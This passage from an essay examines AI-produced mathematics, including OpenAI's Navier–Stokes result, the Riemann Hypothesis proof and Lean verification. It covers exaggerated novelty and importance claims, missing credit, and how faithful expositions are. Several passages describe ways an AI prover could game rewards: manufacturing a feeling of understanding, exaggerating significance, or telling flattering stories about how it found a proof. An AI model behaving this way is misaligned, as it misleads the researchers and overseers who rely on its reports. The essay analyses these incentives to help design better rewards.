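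Tao also thinks good problems can run out. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that people are mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions secret, which would reverse a long tradition of openness.

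This argument is compatible with what he says in his slides, that the supply of mathematical problems is infinite and their difficulty has no upper limit. Almost all of those problems are of no interest, as Barkeshli and colleagues' example shows, and fruitful ones can be scarce among them. If anything, the argument makes theorem choice more important, because a prover that solves a good problem also removes it as a guide for everyone else.

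Many leading mathematicians share at least part of this view. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) introduces a declaration that 25 Fields medallists issued in September. The declaration states that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics and the mathematical community. This objection applies even to carefully chosen benchmarks such as Bloom's list, which encourages companies to compete over the problems that people in the field value most.

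So far, the evidence of harm is mostly testimony. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. His account supports the worry about disruption, but it doesn't show that mathematics will end up with fewer ideas. Testing that would require comparing fields where AI solved the main problems early with similar fields where it didn't, and it's too soon to do so.

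There is also some evidence on the other side. Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 gave Bloom something to explore. When he tried to understand it, he reinterpreted its matrices in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this a more natural way to see the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that people haven't yet properly digested these proofs, and that their impact will depend on experts understanding the ideas in them. Tao wouldn't necessarily disagree, since the "Math 2.0" of his title is a future in which AI tools support mathematicians' understanding and its role in applications.

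Tao's proposal makes it harder to design a reward. If a prover works from a fixed list of theorems and a kernel checks its proofs, the prover has nobody to persuade. But this setup rewards proving theorems, the activity Tao wants people to stop optimizing in isolation. Rewarding a system for improving human understanding would fit his goals much better. Developers would then need a way to measure understanding, and if they asked people whether a proof had taught them something, a system could raise its score by making them feel they had learned something even when they hadn't.

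## Claims that a verified result is important

Lean can check a proof without an explanation of why the theorem matters, but people who announce a theorem nearly always give one. They claim that the theorem is new, difficult or important, or that an AI system found it without human help. Once Lean has accepted the proof, an author can gain more by exaggerating these claims than by making the proof look more convincing.

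Claims that a verified theorem is new, difficult or important, or that an AI proved it on its own, need evidence other than the Lean kernel's acceptance of the proof. The kernel would accept the same file if someone had published the theorem in 1950, if a student had proved it in an afternoon, if nobody cared about it, or if a mathematician had dictated every step.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Main obstacle |
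|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A literature search, and specialists who know the field | One earlier proof refutes the claim, but no search can fully establish it |
| Difficulty | A record of serious attempts at the same question | People rarely publish failures, and may have attempted a different version |
| Importance | Expert judgment, then use by other people | Judgment is open to influence, and use is slow |
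| Independence from human help | Complete logs, and a repeat of the run by outsiders | The company controls the logs and the model |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 raised all four questions at once.

### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids with viscosity, or internal friction. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit somewhere in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

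Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Under statements A and B, flows stay smooth when no external force acts on them, in unlimited space (A) and in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, where a smooth external force may act on it. A and C could therefore both be true, because a fluid might always flow smoothly without an external force and still break down under one.

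OpenAI proved C and D. The main theorem of its paper *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that, for any viscosity, some smooth force can take a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time.

The smoothness of the force is what makes this hard. The equations say:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

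Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the external force. It is easy to write down an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite and set f equal to the left side, but f will usually become infinite too, which makes the result uninteresting. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the enormous terms on the left cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

The flow it found is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before breakdown, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and the speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. With h = 0.005, when the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and the fluid in it moves about 105 times faster. The core's kinetic energy nevertheless falls by a factor of about 87, because so little fluid is left in it. The vortex alone would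 need an infinite force around its edge, so the construction adds oscillating pulses whose motion supplies the part of the force that would have become infinite.

### How OpenAI and others described it

The announcement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), begins by offering "a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem". It first mentions a force further down, where it describes the result and states clearly that the force is smooth and that the proof establishes C and D. The paper's abstract doesn't mention the force, though a specialist could infer it from the words "starts from rest", since a motionless fluid stays motionless unless something pushes it. A general reader who stopped early would probably conclude that a fluid can break down on its own.

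Experts disagreed more about how much OpenAI's result mattered than about what it had proved. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts write the problem without the force because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow breaks down. On that view, OpenAI solved the problem as written but not as many mathematicians imagine it, and some might call the force a loophole. It also wasn't clear whether the method could work without a force.

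Clay fixed the official description of the problem in 2000, so OpenAI couldn't invent an impressive-sounding problem to suit whatever its system could prove. The description was a check on claims of importance, much as a trusted formal statement is a check on a proof. But a description fixed in advance can still allow a solution that many of its readers didn't have in mind.

A theorem can also become more or less important after it is proved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper that claims breakdown with no external force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as stronger than OpenAI's result. That makes sense, because an unforced breakdown in the same setting would disprove A and also prove C, which allows a force of zero. Hindustan Times' *With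 AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the paper's formal statement matched the real problem, and that a numerical certificate the proof depends on had not been released. If the new proof holds up, OpenAI's theorem will look less important, although its kernel verdict will not change.

A claim of importance can also rely on association. OpenAI's announcement mentions that engineers and scientists use the equations to design aircraft, forecast weather and study blood flow. This is a normal way to introduce the equations, but their usefulness is little evidence that the theorem is useful. As Quanta Magazine points out, real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences.

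Some of the claims were about AI rather than fluids. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Its researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The New York Times that the proof was "a spectacular culmination" of the past twelve months, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The theorem is some evidence for such claims, but one success on a hard problem doesn't show how often the system fails on others.

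### What Lean checked

OpenAI released a Lean proof along with the paper, but Lean did not check everything in the announcement. The table groups the main assertions by what supports them.

| Assertion | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A smooth force can make a fluid at rest break down | The kernel verdict, provided that the formal statement is faithful |
| This is statement C of the official problem | People who compare the theorem with Fefferman's text |
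| The argument in the written paper is correct | Mathematicians who read it |
| The problem had been open for roughly 90 years | The history of the subject |
| OpenAI's system produced the proof | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI didn't see the rival team's unpublished work | OpenAI's account |

The third row may be surprising, because OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves less. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a substantially different argument.

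Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof can establish the main theorem without following the paper's argument, and Hansen thinks it does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But calling the 166-page paper "verified" implies that Lean checked all of the paper's lemmas, when it checked only the theorem and the lemmas in the code.

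### Novelty

Confusion about novelty led to an embarrassing announcement from OpenAI in October 2025. Its vice-president Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed those problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* explains that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he didn't know about. Weil later deleted the post.

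The claim that the problems were "previously unsolved" was false, although finding the papers that solved them was useful and GPT-5 had, in a sense, "found solutions." No proof assistant could have caught the error. If GPT-5 had translated all ten solutions correctly into Lean, the kernel would have accepted them, but the problems would still have been solved before.

A literature search can catch this kind of mistake, but it can't guarantee that a result is new. Suppose that 30% of the problems on a list already have published solutions, and that a careful search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a published solution exists is still about 8%. The chance is probably higher for problems that an AI system solves, since problems that people have already solved tend to be easier, and the system may have learned the solution in training. In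 Feng and colleagues' study of Aletheia, nine of the 13 correct answers to the intended questions were already in the literature.

A new theorem may also depend on old ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian Magazine dates the problem to 1946 and calls the solution clever. But a reader on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted commentary in which mathematicians objected that the write-up hadn't properly cited closely related ideas. They said they would assume that a human author who left out such work didn't know about it. That assumption is much weaker for a model trained on a large part of the literature.

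An early copy of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper had a similar problem. None of its 16 references was to work by Diego Córdoba or Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing a way to make fluid equations break down under a force. They combined infinitely many layers of smooth flow into one that breaks down, but the combined force was rough, and Clay's problem requires a smooth one. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. On 10 September, two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) cited references 6 to 8 of the paper as work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, so OpenAI had evidently added them, which changed how original the proof looked but not the theorem itself.

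Of the four claims, novelty is probably the easiest to train a system to make honestly. A developer could ask the system for the probability q that its theorem is new, have someone else search the literature, and give a reward of 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the search finds no earlier proof and 0 if it does. If such searches find an earlier proof 40% of the time, a system that always claims certainty averages a reward of 0.60, while one that always says 60% averages 0.76. Persuasive writing doesn't raise the reward, which depends only on q and the search result. The system could still gain by working in obscure areas where searches tend to miss earlier proofs.

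### Difficulty and human help

OpenAI's announcement says the problem had been unresolved for roughly 90 years. This is strong evidence of difficulty only if people spent those years on the question that OpenAI answered. Most experts studied the equations without a force, and Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could break down. People who thought breakdown was impossible would presumably have been trying to prove smoothness. Serious attempts to show breakdown with a force seem to cover only a few years and involve a handful of people. The problem still wasn't easy, since those specialists hadn't solved it, but the 90-year figure overstates the evidence for its difficulty.

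Computing effort is another possible measure, but it only shows how hard the problem was for one system with one set of hints. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent running continuously for roughly a century, and Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars. But the agents may have duplicated much of each other's work, and a better model might need far less computing.

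The hints also matter for the claim that the system did the work itself. OpenAI describes the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system", but its own account includes a good deal of human direction. Researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, along with easier problems. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to share each group's best insights with other groups. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. This direction doesn't amount to writing the proof, but it involved choosing which ideas to pursue, which is a large part of research.

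A result that Anthropic reported in August 2026 gives better evidence of independence. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a staff member with no mathematical training asked a version of Claude to attempt the Riemann Hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them. The previous record was about 42%. The staff member could hardly have supplied the key ideas. Mathematicians later condensed the argument, so the independence applies to the discovery more than to the finished paper.

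There was also a dispute about where the ideas for the Navier–Stokes result came from. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using the forced approach with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's, and had proved a breakdown for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to the forced approach after news of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says it started after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied using their prompts or proofs. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

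Lean can't show whether the system found the proof independently. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check the mathematics, but nobody outside the company can inspect the training. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the rumor helped somewhat, because it suggested that these problems might be within reach. Outsiders could test the system's independence by giving the same model only the official problem statement and recording everything it does, but OpenAI hasn't released the model yet.

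### Hundreds of results at once

Claims of significance are much harder to check when many papers are released at once. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, only some of which it had formalized. If every manuscript claimed a new result and 95% of those claims were right, about 36 would still be wrong, and a reader wouldn't know which. If a specialist needed two working days to assess the novelty and importance of each manuscript, the full set would take one person about six years. A proof kernel can check whether the formalized proofs are correct, but not whether the results are new or important.

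The formal proofs could also make the other manuscripts look more reliable than they are, because readers who hear that Lean has checked many results in a collection may trust all of it. The checked results are some evidence about the rest, since the same system wrote them all, but developers may have formalized the results that were easiest to formalize or the ones they trusted most.

At a meeting at the Royal Society in London later that month, mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers while keeping the details of other results secret. They thought the secrecy risked creating an "illusion of progress", according to Hindustan Times. Three days before the meeting, OpenAI had announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists, which bears on another Millennium problem.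 But the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. The public heard that the result was important before anyone outside could check that it was true.

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe their large collection of AI-written research more cautiously. They gave groups of AI agents a topic, told them to make progress, and released the output unedited. They estimate that a full review would take months, and they say explicitly that they don't claim all the results are correct or new. Their example shows that researchers can release a large collection without inflated claims, although two university researchers had less to gain from publicity than a company selling AI models.

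### Whether verification lends unearned weight

Verification should make an announcement more impressive to some extent, because a false theorem has little importance. Suppose a reader would rate a theorem 8 out of 10 for importance if it were true, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that it is, so its expected importance is 4. If the kernel accepts the proof and the reader's estimate rises to 99%, the expected importance rises to 7.9. That increase is justified. The added weight is unjustified only if verification also changes the reader's rating of how important the theorem would be if true.

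An experiment could test whether formal verification makes a theorem seem more important, apart from making its proof more credible. Researchers would show mathematicians announcements of unfamiliar theorems, tell everyone to assume that the proofs are correct, and add "formally verified in Lean" to a random half of the announcements. If this raised the importance ratings, the readers would be treating verification as evidence of importance, which Lean doesn't check. The same experiment would work on AI judges, and it would matter most for them because their ratings can become training rewards.

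Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found that famous names can sway mathematicians who are uncertain about a claim. A kernel's verdict might similarly sway readers' judgments of a theorem's importance, since most readers are uncertain about the importance of theorems outside their field. This is only a guess, because the experiments tested how names affect confidence in a claim, not how kernel verdicts affect judgments of importance.

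If a developer rewards expert approval only when the kernel accepts a proof, any undeserved importance that judges attach to verified results would be hard to remove. Every rewarded output would be verified, so the judges would overrate all of them. The system would then have to stand out through its claims of significance, and it is much easier to write "resolves a longstanding question" than to find a better theorem. Withholding the kernel's verdict from the judges and giving them a summary that someone else wrote would remove much of this incentive.

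### Checks that already exist

Independent experts are the usual check on claims of importance, and they provided much of the useful information about Navier–Stokes. They identified the force as the main issue and traced the strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But they did so after the announcement, when most people had already heard that an AI had solved a million-dollar problem. Later in September, OpenAI announced that a group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, would advise it on how to assess and communicate new results. Experts who see a draft before it is released can correct the impression it gives, if the company listens to them.

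On 11 September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the Navier–Stokes problem "has apparently been settled" and described its process for evaluating the achievement and assigning credit as deliberately unhurried. The prize rules that unwire.hk described for the Riemann Hypothesis also apply to Navier–Stokes, including the two-year wait and the need for general acceptance. Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), only the institute can award a prize or interpret the rules.

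General acceptance is still a form of approval, but the two-year wait makes it harder to win by persuasion. Critics have time to find gaps or earlier work, and early enthusiasm counts for little. OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the prize, which The Next Web took as a sign of how the company rated its own claim. That seems speculative, since a company that wants to show what its models can do has little need for $1 million and may not want to wait that long for a verdict.

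The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) applies to mathematics more generally. A working group published it in June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It warns that companies use press releases and blog posts to publicize results "on market timelines", before mathematicians have evaluated them, and that these accounts tend to exaggerate the role of AI and undervalue earlier human work. Several of its recommendations bear directly on significance claims:

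- Authors should disclose the tools and computing resources they used.
- They should make an active effort to find and credit the sources behind a result, and say so when they can't.
- Mathematical organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases only in a supporting role.
- Mathematicians should help the public assess the depth, difficulty and significance of results in their own subfields.
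- Policymakers should consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

OpenAI met some of these standards. It published its proof and a fairly detailed account of its methods, but it announced the result before peer review, and its early reference list would not have met the recommendation on credit. The declaration can't force companies to follow its recommendations, and it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions.

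### Waiting for later use

One could argue that claims of importance matter little in the long run, because people will use a theorem if it is important and forget it otherwise, however it was publicized. Use is better evidence than a first impression because it takes time and effort, and a researcher who builds on a useless theorem gets nowhere. Lean can help by showing whether a later formal proof depends on a theorem or only mentions it in a comment.

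But it takes time for people to use a result, as Scholze and Clausen's theorem showed, and they can use only results they have heard of. OpenAI's construction attracted follow-up work almost immediately. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the first two papers about it accepted the result as stated without checking the proof. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) applies the construction's variables to a known solution for flow between walls, but notes that OpenAI's theorem doesn't concern such flows. These papers may turn out to be valuable, but the same construction in an obscure preprint would surely have attracted less work in its first month.

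By contrast, the papers that GPT-5 found in October 2025 solved problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most famous mathematicians of the twentieth century, but the person who maintains the list of those problems didn't know about the solutions. A reward based on later use would have been very small for these papers, partly because nobody had publicized the results enough.

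## Explaining a proof that has already been verified

Hindustan Times points out that for most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so convincing them that a result was true also meant explaining why. With Lean, once the kernel has accepted a proof and people have agreed that the formal statement is the right one, the exposition no longer has to persuade anyone that the theorem holds. But it can still mislead readers about why the theorem holds, and readers who already trust the theorem have less reason to question the explanation.

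### What exposition is for

The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that if a map defined by polynomials has an inverse near every point, it has an inverse everywhere. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, recounts that the AI model Fable disproved it in three or more dimensions. People can verify the counterexample with pen and paper, but doing so gives them little idea of why the conjecture is false or how anyone would think of the counterexample.

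William Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought mathematicians should care most about why a theorem is true, and he measured progress by the growth of human understanding. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) summarizes his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* as a challenge to the idea that mathematics consists of definitions, theorems and proofs.

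Hadari and Koberda describe understanding as grasping how ideas depend on each other clearly enough to question them meaningfully. This suggests testing whether someone understands a proof by asking which step would fail without a given assumption, or whether the method would work on a neighbouring problem. On the day the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians had good grounds for accepting the result, but by this standard they still had to work out which of the proof's ideas mattered and where else those ideas might lead. According to *Гипотеза Римана*, the certifiers expected this work to follow.

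Machine checking should make a proof easier to explain, because the explanation no longer has to establish that the proof is correct. The word "clearly" can hide a gap in an unchecked proof, but once the kernel has accepted the proof, an author can use the word just to mark steps that readers needn't spend time on. The author can give three pages to the main idea and one sentence to forty pages of routine estimates, or describe the approaches that failed.

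However, people used to learn a lot from checking proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, cite the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's view that a proof should let readers reach the conclusion for themselves, without relying on the author's testimony. Readers also don't need to trust the author if a kernel has verified the proof, but those who stop there are relying on the checker instead of reaching the conclusion for themselves.

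Writing a proof also teaches the writer. Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, considers writing an irreplaceable step in understanding an argument, and says that a paper once certified that its author had taken that step. Hadari and Koberda give an example of the change. In September 2026, a journal asked one of them for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author, and he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. A note at the end disclosed AI help but was too vague to show how much the author had contributed. The mathematics might have been excellent, but he could no longer take the paper as evidence that somebody understood it.

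Terence Tao published a "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample and disclosed that it reported AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to the trick where a chess novice plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice is guaranteed a win or two draws without understanding either game. Similarly, someone could publish one AI system's proof with another's explanation and understand neither. The comparison seems unfair to Tao, who is an expert mathematician, and readers can learn from an explanation whoever wrote it.

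### Whether correctness makes a proof valuable

Many philosophers hold what Weatherall and Wolfson call the Standard View, that an ordinary proof establishes its theorem because someone could, in principle, turn it into a formal one. On this view, a Lean proof is complete and the English version is a sketch of it.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. People may learn nothing from a correct proof, and some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. (Wiles's flawed 1993 proof is a natural example.) They think formal correctness matches good mathematical reasoning only because logicians designed formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already used. They say the value lies in the definitions, conjectures and techniques that people develop while looking for a proof.

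In 1999, Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts by searching for proofs. A Lean proof that nobody can read comes close to being such an oracle, but the Lean file also contains a complete argument that people can study.

HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports on interviews, all recorded before Alpöge's announcement, in which mathematicians imagined a verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody understood. Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't count an unreadable Lean proof of 20 billion tokens as a proof for himself. But Ken Ono noted that hundreds or even thousands of papers assume that the hypothesis is true. With any correct proof, even an unreadable one, their conclusions would no longer depend on an unproved assumption. That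 benefit would be large, but only because mathematicians had already derived so much from the hypothesis.

Daniel Litt distinguished between a proof that people don't understand because nobody has explained it well and one that is too complex to read in a lifetime. Better exposition can fix only the first problem. Litt thought a proof of the second kind would make mathematicians more confident in something they already believed but change little else. Tao's example was the theorem that four colours are enough for any flat map. Computers checked its enormous number of cases, but mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof. A guide to those cases could be accurate without giving readers the kind of explanation they want.

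### What makes an exposition faithful

A faithful exposition of a verified proof gives the argument the proof uses, shows where the difficulty lies, and states the limits of the result and of the explanation. It doesn't have to be complete. A one-page summary can be faithful if it identifies the hard part and states that this part is omitted.

Explaining how a proof works is also different from explaining how someone found it. A one-page proof may have taken months of wrong turns to find. Anyone can check an explanation of how the proof works against the proof itself, but checking an account of its discovery requires a record of what happened.

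An appealing explanation of a proof can fail by describing a different proof. Suppose Lean has accepted a proof by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. The proof confirms the formula for n = 1, then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. But the explanation describes the proof as pairing the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on, so that each pair adds up to n + 1. Pairing is a good argument, and many readers will prefer it.

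But the substitution misleads a reader who wants to reuse the method. Pairing doesn't work for the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, because 1 + 16 is 17 while 4 + 9 is 13. Induction does work, and proves that the first n squares add up to n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. A reader of the exposition would wrongly conclude that the verified method can't be extended to squares. The author could avoid this by presenting the pairing argument as a second proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper raised a similar problem, because some of its arguments differed from those in the Lean code.

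An exposition can also follow the right argument but mislead readers about which part was new. One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 is about how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with a thousand or more dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Miller called this research misconduct. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

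Such an exposition isn't faithful even if every mathematical sentence in it is true. Readers will misjudge where the difficulty lay and may never find the earlier paper, which could be the best place to learn the key idea.

Another of the ten results proves that some groups (algebraic structures that often describe symmetries) are not sofic, meaning roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate them. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". So an accurate account would have given credit for the combination and cited the two papers for the ideas behind it. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, but blamed the company's publicity for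 the wrong impression.

Lean doesn't reveal this kind of omission. If a formal proof relies only on the standard axioms, it has to include a proof of every borrowed result that isn't already in Mathlib. The kernel checks a lemma from a 2016 paper the same way it checks one that the system invented yesterday.

Analogies are harder to judge. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A much simpler example of the same tension is that a whole number divisible by 1,024 and strictly between −1,024 and 1,024 has to be 0. This is easy to follow and may leave readers feeling that they understand how the proof works, but it doesn't explain how to construct the objects or why the argument leads to 1/2. The analogy would be a faithful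 introduction if the author added that the construction is the hard part, but misleading otherwise.

### Guides to the Riemann Hypothesis proof

Readers normally rely on a proof's author to confirm that an explanation of it is accurate, but Alpöge couldn't do this for all of his proof. His note traces the approach to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be.

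He acknowledged in a footnote that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had supplied. He had based his description of them on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies higher-rank automorphic forms, an advanced area of number theory, as a particular weak point. He stated the limits of his exposition unusually well, but his account of those parts was still only as good as a summary he couldn't fully check.

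Alpöge said he hadn't released a written proof because it would have been unreadable, and described a draft of more than 250,000 pages. He later said the number was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He also said the Lean code contained a lot of obvious garbage but still compiled. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expected mathematicians working together could reduce the argument to under 10,000 readable pages, and possibly under 1,000.

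Siniša Slijepčević, who led a team at the University of Zagreb, said in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten accounts of the proof's basic ideas appeared within 24 hours. He estimated that they covered only a superficial 15 to 20% of the proof and left out its key construction, a complicated object called the theta tower. Even if everything in those accounts was accurate, they could have misled readers about what made the theorem hard.

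Slijepčević's team then spent four days on the construction. Several dozen AI agents worked from a shared database, while mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep the agents from getting lost. He describes the work as mostly engineering and, to a lesser extent, mathematics. He says it also revealed that several key steps use results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code didn't mention. His account of his own team's success needs outside confirmation, but it shows how an exposition can restore information that the formal proof left out.

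Others wrote at different levels of detail. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps. The rh-lean-roadmap project published a 1,687-page account, and Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a 1,155-page one. AI did much of the work on the two long texts, and nobody had completed an independent human review of either when Root.cz reported on them.

The Lean library was shrinking at the same time. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines, down from 17.4 million. They also released a more readable version of 300,000 lines, about four times as long. A reward for short proofs, like AlphaProof's, would favor the shorter version even though it is harder to read.

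People can check all these guides against the Lean code, because it is public. A program can check whether the final theorem depends on the lemmas named in a guide, and flag any dependencies that the guide omits. But a person or an AI judge still has to decide whether the guide's English matches the Lean, and a list of dependencies doesn't show which of a hundred thousand lemmas contains the important idea. The guide also has to specify which version of the library it explains, since a proof with 99.6% fewer lines may work differently in places.

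Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician can now read and verify the whole proof, but that it would probably take several years. He hopes for a much shorter and more elegant proof that people can understand intuitively, and says mathematicians agree that the current proof isn't like that. If someone finds one, the current guides will still describe Alpöge and Claude's argument accurately, but few people will need them.

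### The story of how ten results were found

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results with the same model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. For each result, OpenAI also released a different type of explanation, "a model's narration of its thinking process".

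In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) describes this narration as an AI-written document that reconstructs how the model developed each proof, based on its reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while it works on a problem. OpenAI didn't publish the traces or the prompts.

Outsiders can therefore compare the manuscripts with the Lean code and with earlier papers, which is how Miller and others found the borrowed ideas. They can't do much to check the narration beyond looking for contradictions with the proof, and a false account of how a correct proof was found needn't contradict it. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could tell if the narration presented an idea from the prompt as a sudden insight or left out 50 failed attempts.

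The model's reasoning trace matters for the dispute about credit. It might mention the 2016 paper or its authors if the model recalled the argument from its training data, or show the steps if the model worked out the argument again. The published narration can't establish which happened because it is a model's retelling. Willison considered the release "a decent level of transparency" but wanted to see the prompts.

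If human or AI judges rated such narrations during training, they would presumably favor a good story, with a clear obstacle and a decisive idea. A faithful account of a long search may be dull and confusing. A developer could reduce this incentive by giving an independent reader the original traces and rewarding only the claims that the traces support. Publishing the traces would let other people repeat the check.

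Anthropic published such a record for an earlier result about the zeros of the zeta function. *How the one-half result was found* is a 68-page transcript of one Claude agent's work, with notes that direct readers to the most important messages. About fifty minutes in, for example, the agent objected that a quantity in its instructions was zero in every case it could compute, so there was nothing to study. According to the notes, the agent never used a search tool, and every citation came from its memory, its instructions or files it had read. Readers can check these claims against the messages.

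However, the transcript contains little evidence of how the agent found the argument, which is what readers would most like to see. According to the notes, the agent wrote out the whole argument in one go after about 37 minutes of near silence. The transcript shows when the argument appeared and what came before it, but even an honest and complete record of what a model wrote can leave out much of how the model made a discovery.

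### Rewarding explanations

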